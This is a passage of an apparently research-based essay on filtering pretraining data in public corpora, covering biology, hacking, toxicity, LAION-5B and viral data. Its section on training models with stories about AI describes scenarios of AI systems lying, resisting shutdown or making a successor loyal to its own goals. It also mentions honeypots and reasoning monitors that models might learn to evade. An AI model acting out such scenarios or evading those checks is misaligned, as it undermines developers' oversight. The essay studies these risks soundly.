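| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

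In the largest model, recovering the knowledge took about 20 times as much text with suppression as with filtering alone. The advantage also grew with model size, although Glarou and Jaggi used slightly different settings for the largest model and trained each model only once. Suppression did some damage to the models' knowledge of biology but little to their general knowledge.

All the methods eventually failed, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. Filtering alone looks less effective at larger scale, since the largest model was pretrained on about nine times as much text as the smallest but needed slightly less medical text to recover.

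Suppression also has to happen during training, so nobody can build it into a dataset. A developer who wanted to use it would need the dangerous documents that a public dataset had removed, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the ones they had removed.

### Why the measurements differ so much

A 1-billion-parameter model overcame document filtering after about 100,000 tokens of further training, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 305 million tokens, roughly 3,000 times as many. Both teams used sensible methods.

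| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy subject | Biology related to weapons | Medicine | Medicine |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion | 1.03 billion |
| What they measured after further training | Answers to test questions | Loss on medical papers | Loss on medical papers |
| Result | Resisted 305 million tokens | Token filtering about 9 times as resistant as document filtering | 0.10 million tokens after filtering, 2.09 million with suppression |

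Much of the difference probably comes from how recovery is defined. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning their vocabulary, style and the usual order of an abstract, without knowing about any particular treatment. To answer a question about a specific mutation, it has to know the fact itself. A small amount of text may therefore be enough to lower the loss but far too little to teach the model such facts.

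The target for a filtered model also depends on how much the unfiltered model knows. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model was pretrained on only about 21 billion tokens, so its knowledge of medicine was fairly easy to match. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 26 times as much text, and their unfiltered model answered half of the original WMDP-Bio questions correctly.

Medicine is also a very broad subject. Pages about sport, cooking and insurance all mention it, and a model trained on biology texts already has much of the background. The weapons-related questions cover a narrower area, so a filter is more likely to remove most of the relevant text.

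Even results for the same method can be hard to compare. Token filtering was 13 times as resistant as RMU in Rathi and Radford's experiments but only about 1.5 times as resistant in Glarou and Jaggi's, which gave RMU an advantage by applying it to a model trained on filtered data. Someone choosing a filter for a public corpus would need results from one shared test, at several model sizes.

### Specific facts and general skills

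How well a filter works also depends on how much of a capability the model can learn from the remaining text. Marosi and Antal (2026) studied this in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* using chess, where it is easy to identify exactly which examples teach a skill.

In one experiment, models trained on records of chess games got no practice at choosing a reply when the king was in check. They often suggested illegal moves. But among the legal replies, a model's top choice matched the move in the actual game 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. The model had learned what a good move looks like from the rest of the game and lacked only the rule for answering a check.

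Marosi and Antal found a formula for what remains after filtering:

fraction of the odds remaining = (f + τ) ÷ (1 + τ)

The odds are a model's odds of giving a legal reply to check, relative to those of a fully trained model that is equally good at everything else. The fraction of relevant examples that the filter misses is f, and τ (tau) is how much the rest of the corpus teaches the skill, relative to the skill's own examples. In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.015 later.

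| | Early in training (τ = 0.15) | Later (τ = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter misses nothing | 13% | 1.5% |
| Filter misses a tenth | 22% | 11% |

A perfect filter becomes more effective as the model improves, but the gains soon level off for a filter that misses a tenth of the examples. The fraction a filter misses, which also appears in the exposure formula, therefore matters more for better models. The equation predicted the results well for this chess rule and for the capitals of countries, but less well for other skills.

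The same progress also makes a missing skill easier to restore. When Marosi and Antal put the withheld examples back, their most advanced chess models learned the rule with less than 1% of the text that a new model needed, or 3% to 7.5% counting the warm-up steps before the examples returned. Their explanation reconciles two of Rathi and Radford's findings that seem to conflict. Filtering leaves a bigger gap in larger models, but closing that gap takes a smaller share of the original training.

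A 7-billion-parameter model regained a programming language in much the same way. Programming languages have a lot in common, so a model that knows several has little left to learn about another.

Capitals are facts rather than skills, yet the models could partly learn them from other text. Whether filtering removes a piece of knowledge may depend less on whether it is a fact or a skill than on how often the remaining text implies it. Thousands of pages imply that Paris is the capital of France, while the result of one laboratory experiment might appear in three papers.

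Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from other people's experiments in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The effects of filtering seem to last when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. Filtering has worked less well for general tendencies such as toxicity and for niche scientific topics, perhaps because the rest of the field stays in the corpus. They also mention a filter that did not work for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Developers seldom publish how much they removed, so it is hard to tell why some filters fail.

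### Moonshot's filter for hacking

Hacking is hard to filter out because it draws on ordinary programming skill. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters that it announced in October 2026. The company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

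Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, which few companies do, and published the comparison. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
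| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found K3 better at hacking than any open-weight model available in June 2026.

This was not a test of filtering before pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Maier's (2026) newsletter summary of the announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that Moonshot traced the growing ability to security material in the text used between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Filtering the original corpus might have achieved more, but the model would still have learned to read code and find mistakes in it.

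Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures, it met that standard, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher. But the standard gets weaker whenever a competitor releases a more capable model.

Independent testing supports the view that a lot of ability remained. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model matched Claude Mythos 5, one of the strongest closed models of June 2026, on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed the hardest range.

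### What a shared public filter could supply

The case for a shared filter is strongest in biology and similar subjects, where dangerous knowledge is mostly specific findings. Researchers have also begun filtering the training data of protein sequence models, as in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

The maintainers of a public corpus could run the filter once, and everyone who used the corpus would benefit. They could also publish the classifier, so that companies with their own crawlers could run it on text that isn't in any public dataset.

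Publishing a filter would also let other people copy and criticise it. Several leading companies have mentioned filtering harmful text out of their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the results. Without those details, outsiders can't easily turn the practice into a norm. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and their filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can test the filter and try to improve it.

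Maintainers of a public corpus would have to accept losing some useful documents. Used alone, the keyword list deletes one document in twelve, many of them harmless, which makes the corpus less useful to biologists. Adding the classifier would reduce this loss with little extra compute. Token filtering could reduce it further, but Rathi and Radford found that small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective.

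Developers might also resist removing any text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models trained on limited data can perform best with no quality filtering. That result doesn't cover safety filters, but it suggests that developers will become less willing to discard documents as good text runs short.

Publishing a filter carries a risk because someone could use it to collect dangerous documents instead of removing them. The maintainers could require researchers to apply for access to the removed documents, as BigScience did with parts of ROOTS. Approved researchers could then study the documents or use them for suppression.

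Public corpora ship with some safety filters. Casper and colleagues describe blocking sites with a lot of adult or toxic content as common but not standardised, and cite Dolma and FineWeb among others. Filters for dangerous technical knowledge seem to be much less common. O'Brien and colleagues had to add one to DCLM, and the papers on Common Pile and Common Corpus don't describe one. EleutherAI worked on both Common Pile and the *Deep Ignorance* filter in 2025, so it would be well placed to combine them. Making the filtered version the standard download would probably matter more than refining the filter, because developers such as the MobileLLM-R2 team tend to keep the filters that come with a corpus.

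## Filtering toxic text and text about AI

Developers use biology filters to keep certain knowledge out of a model, which is a fairly clear aim. They use other filters to change how a model behaves. Most of these remove insults, pornography or propaganda so that the model won't imitate them, and a few researchers have begun to remove text about AI itself. These filters are harder to judge, because a model can learn slurs without producing them.

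### Word lists

The simplest filter is a blocklist of words, such as the one Google's researchers used for C4. That list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where wrongly blocking a word does almost no harm.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. Filtering with the list had removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8%, but those pages held 21% of the tokens. Long pages are more likely to contain a listed word by chance. If one in every 10,000 words of text is on the list, a 400-word page has about a 4% chance of being removed, and a 4,000-word page has about a 33% chance.

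The researchers then sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a hand-checked sample of 50, 22% of the deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. The list correctly removed most of these pages, but it also removed a lot of ordinary writing about LGBTQIA+ communities.

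It also removed 42% of the pages that a dialect classifier labelled African American English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. But in *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers to check C4 pages the same classifier had picked out, and only 23% of the pages it was most confident about had recognisable features of the dialect. Many were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so the 42% may partly reflect the list's removal of spam and song lyrics.

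A blocklist is also easy to evade. Deas and colleagues found offensive pages that stayed in C4 because their writers had respelled a listed word or replaced some of its letters with asterisks.

Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists on web text. Five years later, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most developers still use simple rules that remove particular web addresses or explicit profanity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of sexual material and personal data, and leaves detectors for individual harms to future work.

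### Classifiers and language-model judges

A quality classifier compares each page with a small reference set of text that somebody considers good, such as Wikipedia. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain the usual method. Software turns every page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the classifier learns to tell reference pages from ordinary crawled ones. The developer then keeps the pages with the highest scores. For an ideal classifier, the score is:

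score = p(reference) ÷ (p(reference) + p(crawl))

The two terms are the probabilities of finding such a page in the reference set and in the crawl. Suppose history articles make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the crawl, while maths puzzles make up 1% and 0.1%. History scores 0.67 and the puzzles score 0.91, although the reference set contains ten times as much history as puzzles. The classifier gives pages higher scores for being unlike the rest of the web as well as for resembling the reference set.

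Nait Saada and colleagues found that models trained on the pages scored highest for quality did better on tests but sometimes got worse at predicting the reference text. They concluded that "quality" in this sense is close to similarity to the reference text in style or subject. A well-written racist essay could therefore score higher than a harmless conversation in dialect.

There is some evidence of this bias. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites research in which GPT-3's quality filter favoured text from larger, wealthier and more urban schools. Deas and colleagues found that 13 of 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. However, that comparison also relied on the unreliable dialect classifier. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, contrary to what one might expect. *Reflections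 and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that filtering pipelines can discard minority dialects and smaller languages because software often misidentifies the language.

The newest method uses a language model to judge pages. The model can take context into account, so it can distinguish a page that encourages self-harm from one that helps people recover. Running a large model on billions of pages costs too much, so developers usually have it label a sample and train a small classifier on the labels. The classifier also learns the large model's mistakes.

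### What the 2025 audit counted

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to audit three million English web pages, one million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Their instructions defined five kinds of harm and told the model to label a page toxic if it promoted one of them and topical if it only discussed one, as a news report or a medical article might.

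| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: misinformation and other ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activity | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-harm, including extreme dieting | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| **Toxic in any category** | **4.1%** | **2.11%** | **3.9%** |
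| Topical in any category | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The totals are slightly lower than the sums of the categories because some pages are toxic in more than one way.

FineWeb's filters seem to have changed the mix of toxic text more than its overall share. Compared with the raw crawl, FineWeb had less than half the share of toxic sexual material but nearly twice the share of toxic material about self-harm. Mendu and colleagues found that FineWeb and C4 contain fewer shopping sites and more pages on news, health and society. Removing dull pages, such as shopping sites, increases the share of everything else, including bad health advice.

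The judge was good but not precise enough to confirm small differences. In a set of pages labelled by two experts, it found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it called toxic were toxic. It performed worst on news reports that quoted hateful statements. The same instructions worked badly with other models, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 found only 3% of the toxic pages.

The 87% may also be too high for the web as a whole, because about a third of the test pages were toxic. Suppose a judge finds 79% of toxic pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. About 98% of its flags are correct if a third of all pages are toxic, but only about 77% are if 4% of pages are toxic. However, the harmless test pages were harder to judge than average, which would make the 87% too low, so the true share of toxic pages could be somewhat higher or lower than 4.1%.

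The audit counted pages, and toxic pages may be longer or shorter than others, so their share of the tokens a model trains on may differ from their share of pages. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a different classifier on a 500-billion-token sample of Olmo 3's training mix and reported that 5.5% of the tokens were in documents classified as harmful.

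### Whether toxic text is worth keeping

Keeping some toxic text in the training data may make a model easier to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4 and added posts from 4chan, an internet forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 the same and varied 4chan's share of the data from 0 to 25%.

Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as:

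entanglement of i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Each v is a vector of length 1. The result is 0 if the concept's vector is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a tiny test model, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity has its own direction, developers can suppress it without damaging much else.

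The team then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Steering worked best. It pushes the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. The scores below run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more toxic.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
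| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan model started out more toxic than the C4 model but ended up less toxic under every treatment. Strong steering brought its toxicity down to 2.6 but also made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering is the better evidence, because it left the 4chan model less toxic than the strongly steered C4 model and did much less damage to its text prediction. The benefit of steering began to shrink when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

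These results mainly concern toxicity, though the team also tested general knowledge, which improved a little with moderate amounts of 4chan. The models were small and were trained on at most 26 billion tokens. Mendu and colleagues found that 2.11% of the pages in C4 were also toxic, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model is trained on no toxic text.

Open-weight models pose a further problem, because anyone who downloads one can leave out the steering and get the more toxic version. Li and colleagues' result is more useful to a developer who controls how people use its model than to the maintainers of a public corpus, who don't know what later developers will do.

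Results from image models are less encouraging, both for filtering and for using toxic data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models produced unsafe images more often as the share of unsafe training images rose, but still produced some when that share was zero, apparently because they could combine harmless elements into unsafe pictures. Further training on only safe images then made every model less safe. Language models may behave differently, but removing unsafe training data clearly doesn't guarantee a safe model.

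### Large budgets and looser filters

Another objection to filtering is that it wastes data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, three Stanford researchers tested this by applying five common filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the sample. The researchers trained models of different sizes on each version of the sample, going through the data repeatedly, and compared the best result from each version.

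The smallest models did better with filtered data, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions. Adding pages with their words in random order also improved the larger models' results, presumably because a shuffled page that mentions "Paris" and "France" still connects the two.

Very few developers could use this finding today. The researchers estimate that the full pool of 240 trillion tokens would become the best choice at around 10³⁰ calculations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. They also expect filtering to remain useful when computing power is scarce.

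The researchers measured only capability, using standard tests and how well models predicted three collections of cleaned or educational text. They didn't measure toxicity or do any post-training, so their results can't show that an unfiltered model would be safe to use.

The study could still affect toxicity indirectly. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* notes that filters for educational text also tend to lower toxicity. If developers with large budgets stop using them, they will lose that reduction and need a separate toxicity filter. The argument about wasted data is much weaker against a toxicity filter, which might remove 4% of pages instead of 98% of the text.

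### Training models on stories about AI

The web contains a lot of fiction, news and safety research about AI systems that lie, seize power or refuse to be switched off. A model trained on this text might behave the same way when told it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means pursuing goals that conflict with what the developers or users intended.

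They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed text about AI, which affected 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, written by other models, in which AI systems faced difficult decisions. The AI systems chose badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

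To measure misalignment, the team used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 4,174 questions based on articles and textbooks about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which the model prefers the bad action, averaged over eight ways of presenting the questions.

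| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The main result is the fall from 45% to 9%, but a model that guessed would score 50%, so 45% is closer to chance than to a consistent preference for harmful answers. The article questions were also an easy test for the last model, because the team had generated an average of 2,815 documents per question in which an AI made the right choice in a similar situation. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so the fall from 40% to 6% on them is better evidence that the training generalised.

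Picking an answer is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. The models were too weak for realistic tests with tools, and pretraining was too expensive for the team to repeat the runs.

All four models then had the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model scored 34% and the model trained with aligned documents scored 9%, so the gap had narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25. Large companies do far more post-training, including reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues left out. Post-training stages can also have opposite effects. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model rose in one stage and fell in the next.

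One result supports Li and colleagues. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the ordinary model. The bad examples may again have made the behaviour easier to correct.

Adding the aligned documents modestly lowered the average score on seven capability tests, from 49% to 45%. When the team added them only in the last tenth of training, the score fell to 47% and most of the benefit remained.

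Minder and colleagues disagree about the timing. Working partly with Swiss public funds and a public supercomputer, they inserted short comments into about 10% of training documents. In these comments, an assistant judged the text in the first person by a written set of values. In their 3-billion-parameter models, comments throughout pretraining reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by about 18 percentage points. Comments added only near the end didn't help with the dilemmas, but still made the model better at resisting users who tried to trick it into harmful answers.

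This disagreement matters for public datasets because, if values have to be in the training data from the start, whoever builds the pretraining corpus has a lot of influence over them. If adding them later works as well, each developer can choose its own documents and a shared corpus matters less. The two teams used different documents and different tests, so it is too early to say who is right.

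Both found that adding good examples worked better than only deleting bad ones. Similarly, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that filtering and rewriting alone couldn't stop a model from drawing unsafe conclusions from safe text.

Some writing about AI may still be worth removing. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out descriptions of honeypots (tests that give a model a seemingly unmonitored chance to misbehave) and of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. The aim would be to stop models from learning how to evade these checks, so this is closer to filtering dangerous knowledge than to teaching good behaviour.

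### Who should choose

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding 1% new text changed the model's answers more than removing 9% of the existing text. Someone who writes documents for a widely used corpus could therefore influence many models, and few of those models' users would know.

Companies seldom disclose how they filter text, but a consortium can publish its criteria, involve the people whose writing might be removed, and let others challenge the results. BigScience did some of this when native speakers set its filters. Deas and colleagues recommend a similar role for speakers of African American English.

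Consultation doesn't produce a single right answer. Deas and colleagues' three annotators were all native speakers who had studied linguistics, and they mostly agreed on whether a native speaker had written a text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.19 on whether the text was appropriate for a language model to produce and slightly below zero on whether it reinforced stereotypes. A company could have hired the same three people and got the same disagreement, but a public process lets other people see the disagreement and how the consortium resolved it. Still, nobody elected BigScience's volunteers, and openness doesn't give a group authority over people who never took part.

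Critics can reasonably object that using public data to shape a model's outlook is political. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes using documents to make models more compassionate towards animals. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) builds post-training data from Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Both projects are open about their aims, and many people would welcome one and object to the other. If a government paid to put either set of values into a standard corpus, some taxpayers would be funding a moral outlook they reject. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that people could use any such method to spread bad values, and leave open which values are best.

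The usual reply, that no corpus is neutral, is true but doesn't justify deliberate persuasion. C4's word list had political effects that nobody seems to have intended. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses classifiers that started with English to select text in other languages, so ideas of quality also carry over between languages. But selecting existing text imperfectly is different from writing new text to persuade and adding it to the corpus unlabelled.

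Public projects can reduce the problem by labelling text instead of deleting it. A corpus could give every page a toxicity score and let each developer choose a cutoff, which would also suit developers who want to keep some toxic text for Li and colleagues' reasons. The default setting would still matter, as it does for a biology filter. Synthetic documents about values could be a separate download that developers must choose to add, labelled with the names of the people who chose the values.

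The case for a shared default is strongest where most people agree. Few people want an AI system that deceives its users or resists being switched off, so a consortium could defend including documents that oppose both behaviors. A default position on eating meat would be much harder to defend.

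## Whether public corpora help or hinder misuse

Anyone can download a public corpus, including people who want a model for fraud, abuse or weapons. Critics of open release add that a published filter shows people what its makers considered dangerous, and that nobody can recall an unfiltered version once it has spread. Supporters reply that outsiders can only check data they can see. Some of the best evidence for both sides comes from LAION-5B, a huge public list of image links.

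### How much a public corpus adds

Openly releasing ordinary web text adds fairly little danger. Every page in FineWeb came from Common Crawl, which got it from a website that anyone could visit. Someone looking for a poison recipe needs only the page that contains it, so trillions of tokens of other text don't help. Pretraining a capable model from scratch takes a great deal of money, so anyone able to do it could probably also pay to crawl the web themselves.

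An archive adds more to the risk of misuse when the original page is gone. If a website deletes a dangerous page, Common Crawl's old files still contain it. A dataset can also add a lot when its makers have done difficult work, such as measuring how mutations change a virus, because those measurements aren't available anywhere until a scientist publishes them.

The worry that filters could help people find dangerous documents is partly right. Even if the maintainers withhold the removed documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, anyone who has the corpus before and after filtering can identify them by comparing the two versions. A crude keyword list removes mostly harmless text, so the comparison is of limited use. A more precise filter discards less harmless text, but this also makes the removed documents more useful to someone seeking dangerous material.

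Old copies of a corpus are the hardest problem. A maintainer can filter the next version, but the filtering only affects people who choose to download that version.

### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

LAION, the nonprofit that won the copyright case in Hamburg, released the dataset LAION-5B. According to its December 2023 notice (LAION, 2023), LAION-5B has more than 5.85 billion entries, drawn from Common Crawl, that link to images but do not contain them. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of the dataset.

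According to Fortune (2023), the audit began in September 2023, when a researcher who had looked at keywords in a public dataset suspected that it contained child sexual abuse material and tipped off David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes several ways of searching for it. Some relied on hashes, or fingerprints, of image files. A cryptographic hash finds exact copies of a known abuse image, and a perceptual hash also finds resized or slightly altered copies. Thiel also searched for images similar to those already found, which turned up new material that outside experts then verified.

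The audit found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and later complained that it had heard about the findings from a journalist only a day before the report came out. The complaint is reasonable because publicity about dangerous links can send people looking for them in copies that are still online.

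The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024. LAION (2024) explains that two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse material. LAION had already computed hashes for its own images in early 2023 to protect against data poisoning, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that the Stanford audit had confirmed, and many of the others were probably dead.

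LAION's "strict upper bound" of 2,236 applies only to material the two organisations already knew about, because a hash list can't identify an image that nobody has reported. LAION also used exact hashes, which miss altered copies.

LAION then had to help people clean their old copies without giving them a list of abuse links, so it also removed tens of millions of other links, mostly ones that software had rated as very likely to be explicit. The less strict of its two new versions leaves out about 65 million links, of which roughly one in 29,000 matched a known abuse image. Anyone with an old copy can delete every link missing from the new one. The same method could hide what a text filter removed, though it would remove more harmless documents, and a determined person could still search the removed documents for harmful ones.

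### What would have happened with closed data

Several companies search their own training data for child sexual abuse images. In 2025 Amazon made hundreds of thousands of reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such material, after scanning data it had gathered for training. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that Amazon removed the images before training. Google and OpenAI also found and reported suspected material, while Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data.

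Closed data can therefore be cleaner than open data, but other people can do less with what is found in it. The LAION-5B investigators reported the original links to law enforcement, according to Fortune (2023). When Amazon reported images to NCMEC, it gave almost no information about where they came from, saying it didn't have the details because of how it sourced the data. NCMEC called the reports "inactionable" because it couldn't trace the images or try to get them taken down.

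Outsiders also misunderstood Amazon's numbers. The reports had a box labelled "Generative AI" ticked, and for six months journalists and politicians took them as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that none of Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated images. They came from automated matching against known images, and Amazon had deliberately set the matching loosely, which produced many false positives. LAION-5B, by contrast, was public, so two organisations could search the same data and compare their counts.

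However, public access doesn't guarantee that anyone will inspect the data. LAION-5B had been public for more than a year before the audit. NudeNet, a set of over 700,000 images for training nudity detectors, is a worse example. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that more than 250 academic works had used or cited the dataset, and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found over 120 images of identified or known victims in it.

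Auditors looking for abuse images need hash lists and legal expertise more than they need the dataset to be public. A developer could give them private access and get much the same result, but would have to invite them first. The LAION audit began because an outsider noticed suspicious keywords. The strongest argument for open data is that outsiders can examine it without an invitation and find problems nobody had thought to look for.

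### Copies and models that stayed in use

LAION asked everyone with the old dataset to delete or clean it, but had no way to check whether they did. The models were even harder to deal with. Thiel's report recommended ending distribution of generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Even so, Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months, until the company Runway removed it the same week the cleaned dataset came out, as ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports.

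By then, many other copies existed. In a November case study, Partnership on AI (2024) wrote that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate abuse images in the dark-web communities it described. Some offenders had trained these models further on real abuse images.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the abuse images in LAION-5B. Partnership on AI also blames the presence of both adult sexual images and ordinary photographs of children in training data, because a model can combine the two. Deleting 2,236 links does not prevent that, so child-safety groups recommend keeping images of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual material.

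Thiel thought a scrape of the whole web should have been confined to research, if anyone made one at all. The case supports that view on timing, because public access exposed the problem only after developers had trained models that nobody could withdraw. Giving only auditors access for a period before the public release would have kept most of the benefit.

### Viruses left out of biology models

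Some developers of biology models exclude dangerous data from training. Evo 2 is a DNA model from the US nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners. It learns to predict the next letter of a genome, much as a language model predicts the next token. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes training the model on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, excluding the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants and animals, including humans).

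Brixi and colleagues then checked whether the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the genomes of the excluded viruses, and its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked in laboratory tests. They released the model's parameters, code and training data, so the project was about as open as it could be while leaving those viruses out.

EvolutionaryScale took a similar approach with the open version of ESM3, its protein-design model. It removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. The open version has 1.4 billion parameters, while the largest version has 98 billion, according to Biohub's *ESM3*.

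These exclusions are easier to define than a filter for dangerous text, because biologists already label sequences by species. The same labels help anyone who wants to put the viruses back. The Arc Institute left the viral genomes out of its training data, but other databases still publish them. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe how some of them trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses. The model became better at predicting other human viruses and at recognising coronavirus variants that escape immunity.

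Few developers have followed these examples. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024. Apart from general-purpose language models, only 1.4% had any documented safeguard, and about a third of those, or roughly six models, filtered their training data. People who adapt an existing model most often start with ESM-2, an older family of protein models trained without this kind of data exclusion.

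### The cost of putting the viruses back

In October 2026, researchers from Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere measured the effects of removing viral proteins from training data in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with the ESM-2 design, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, to fill in hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Some models were trained on a full public collection of proteins and others on filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

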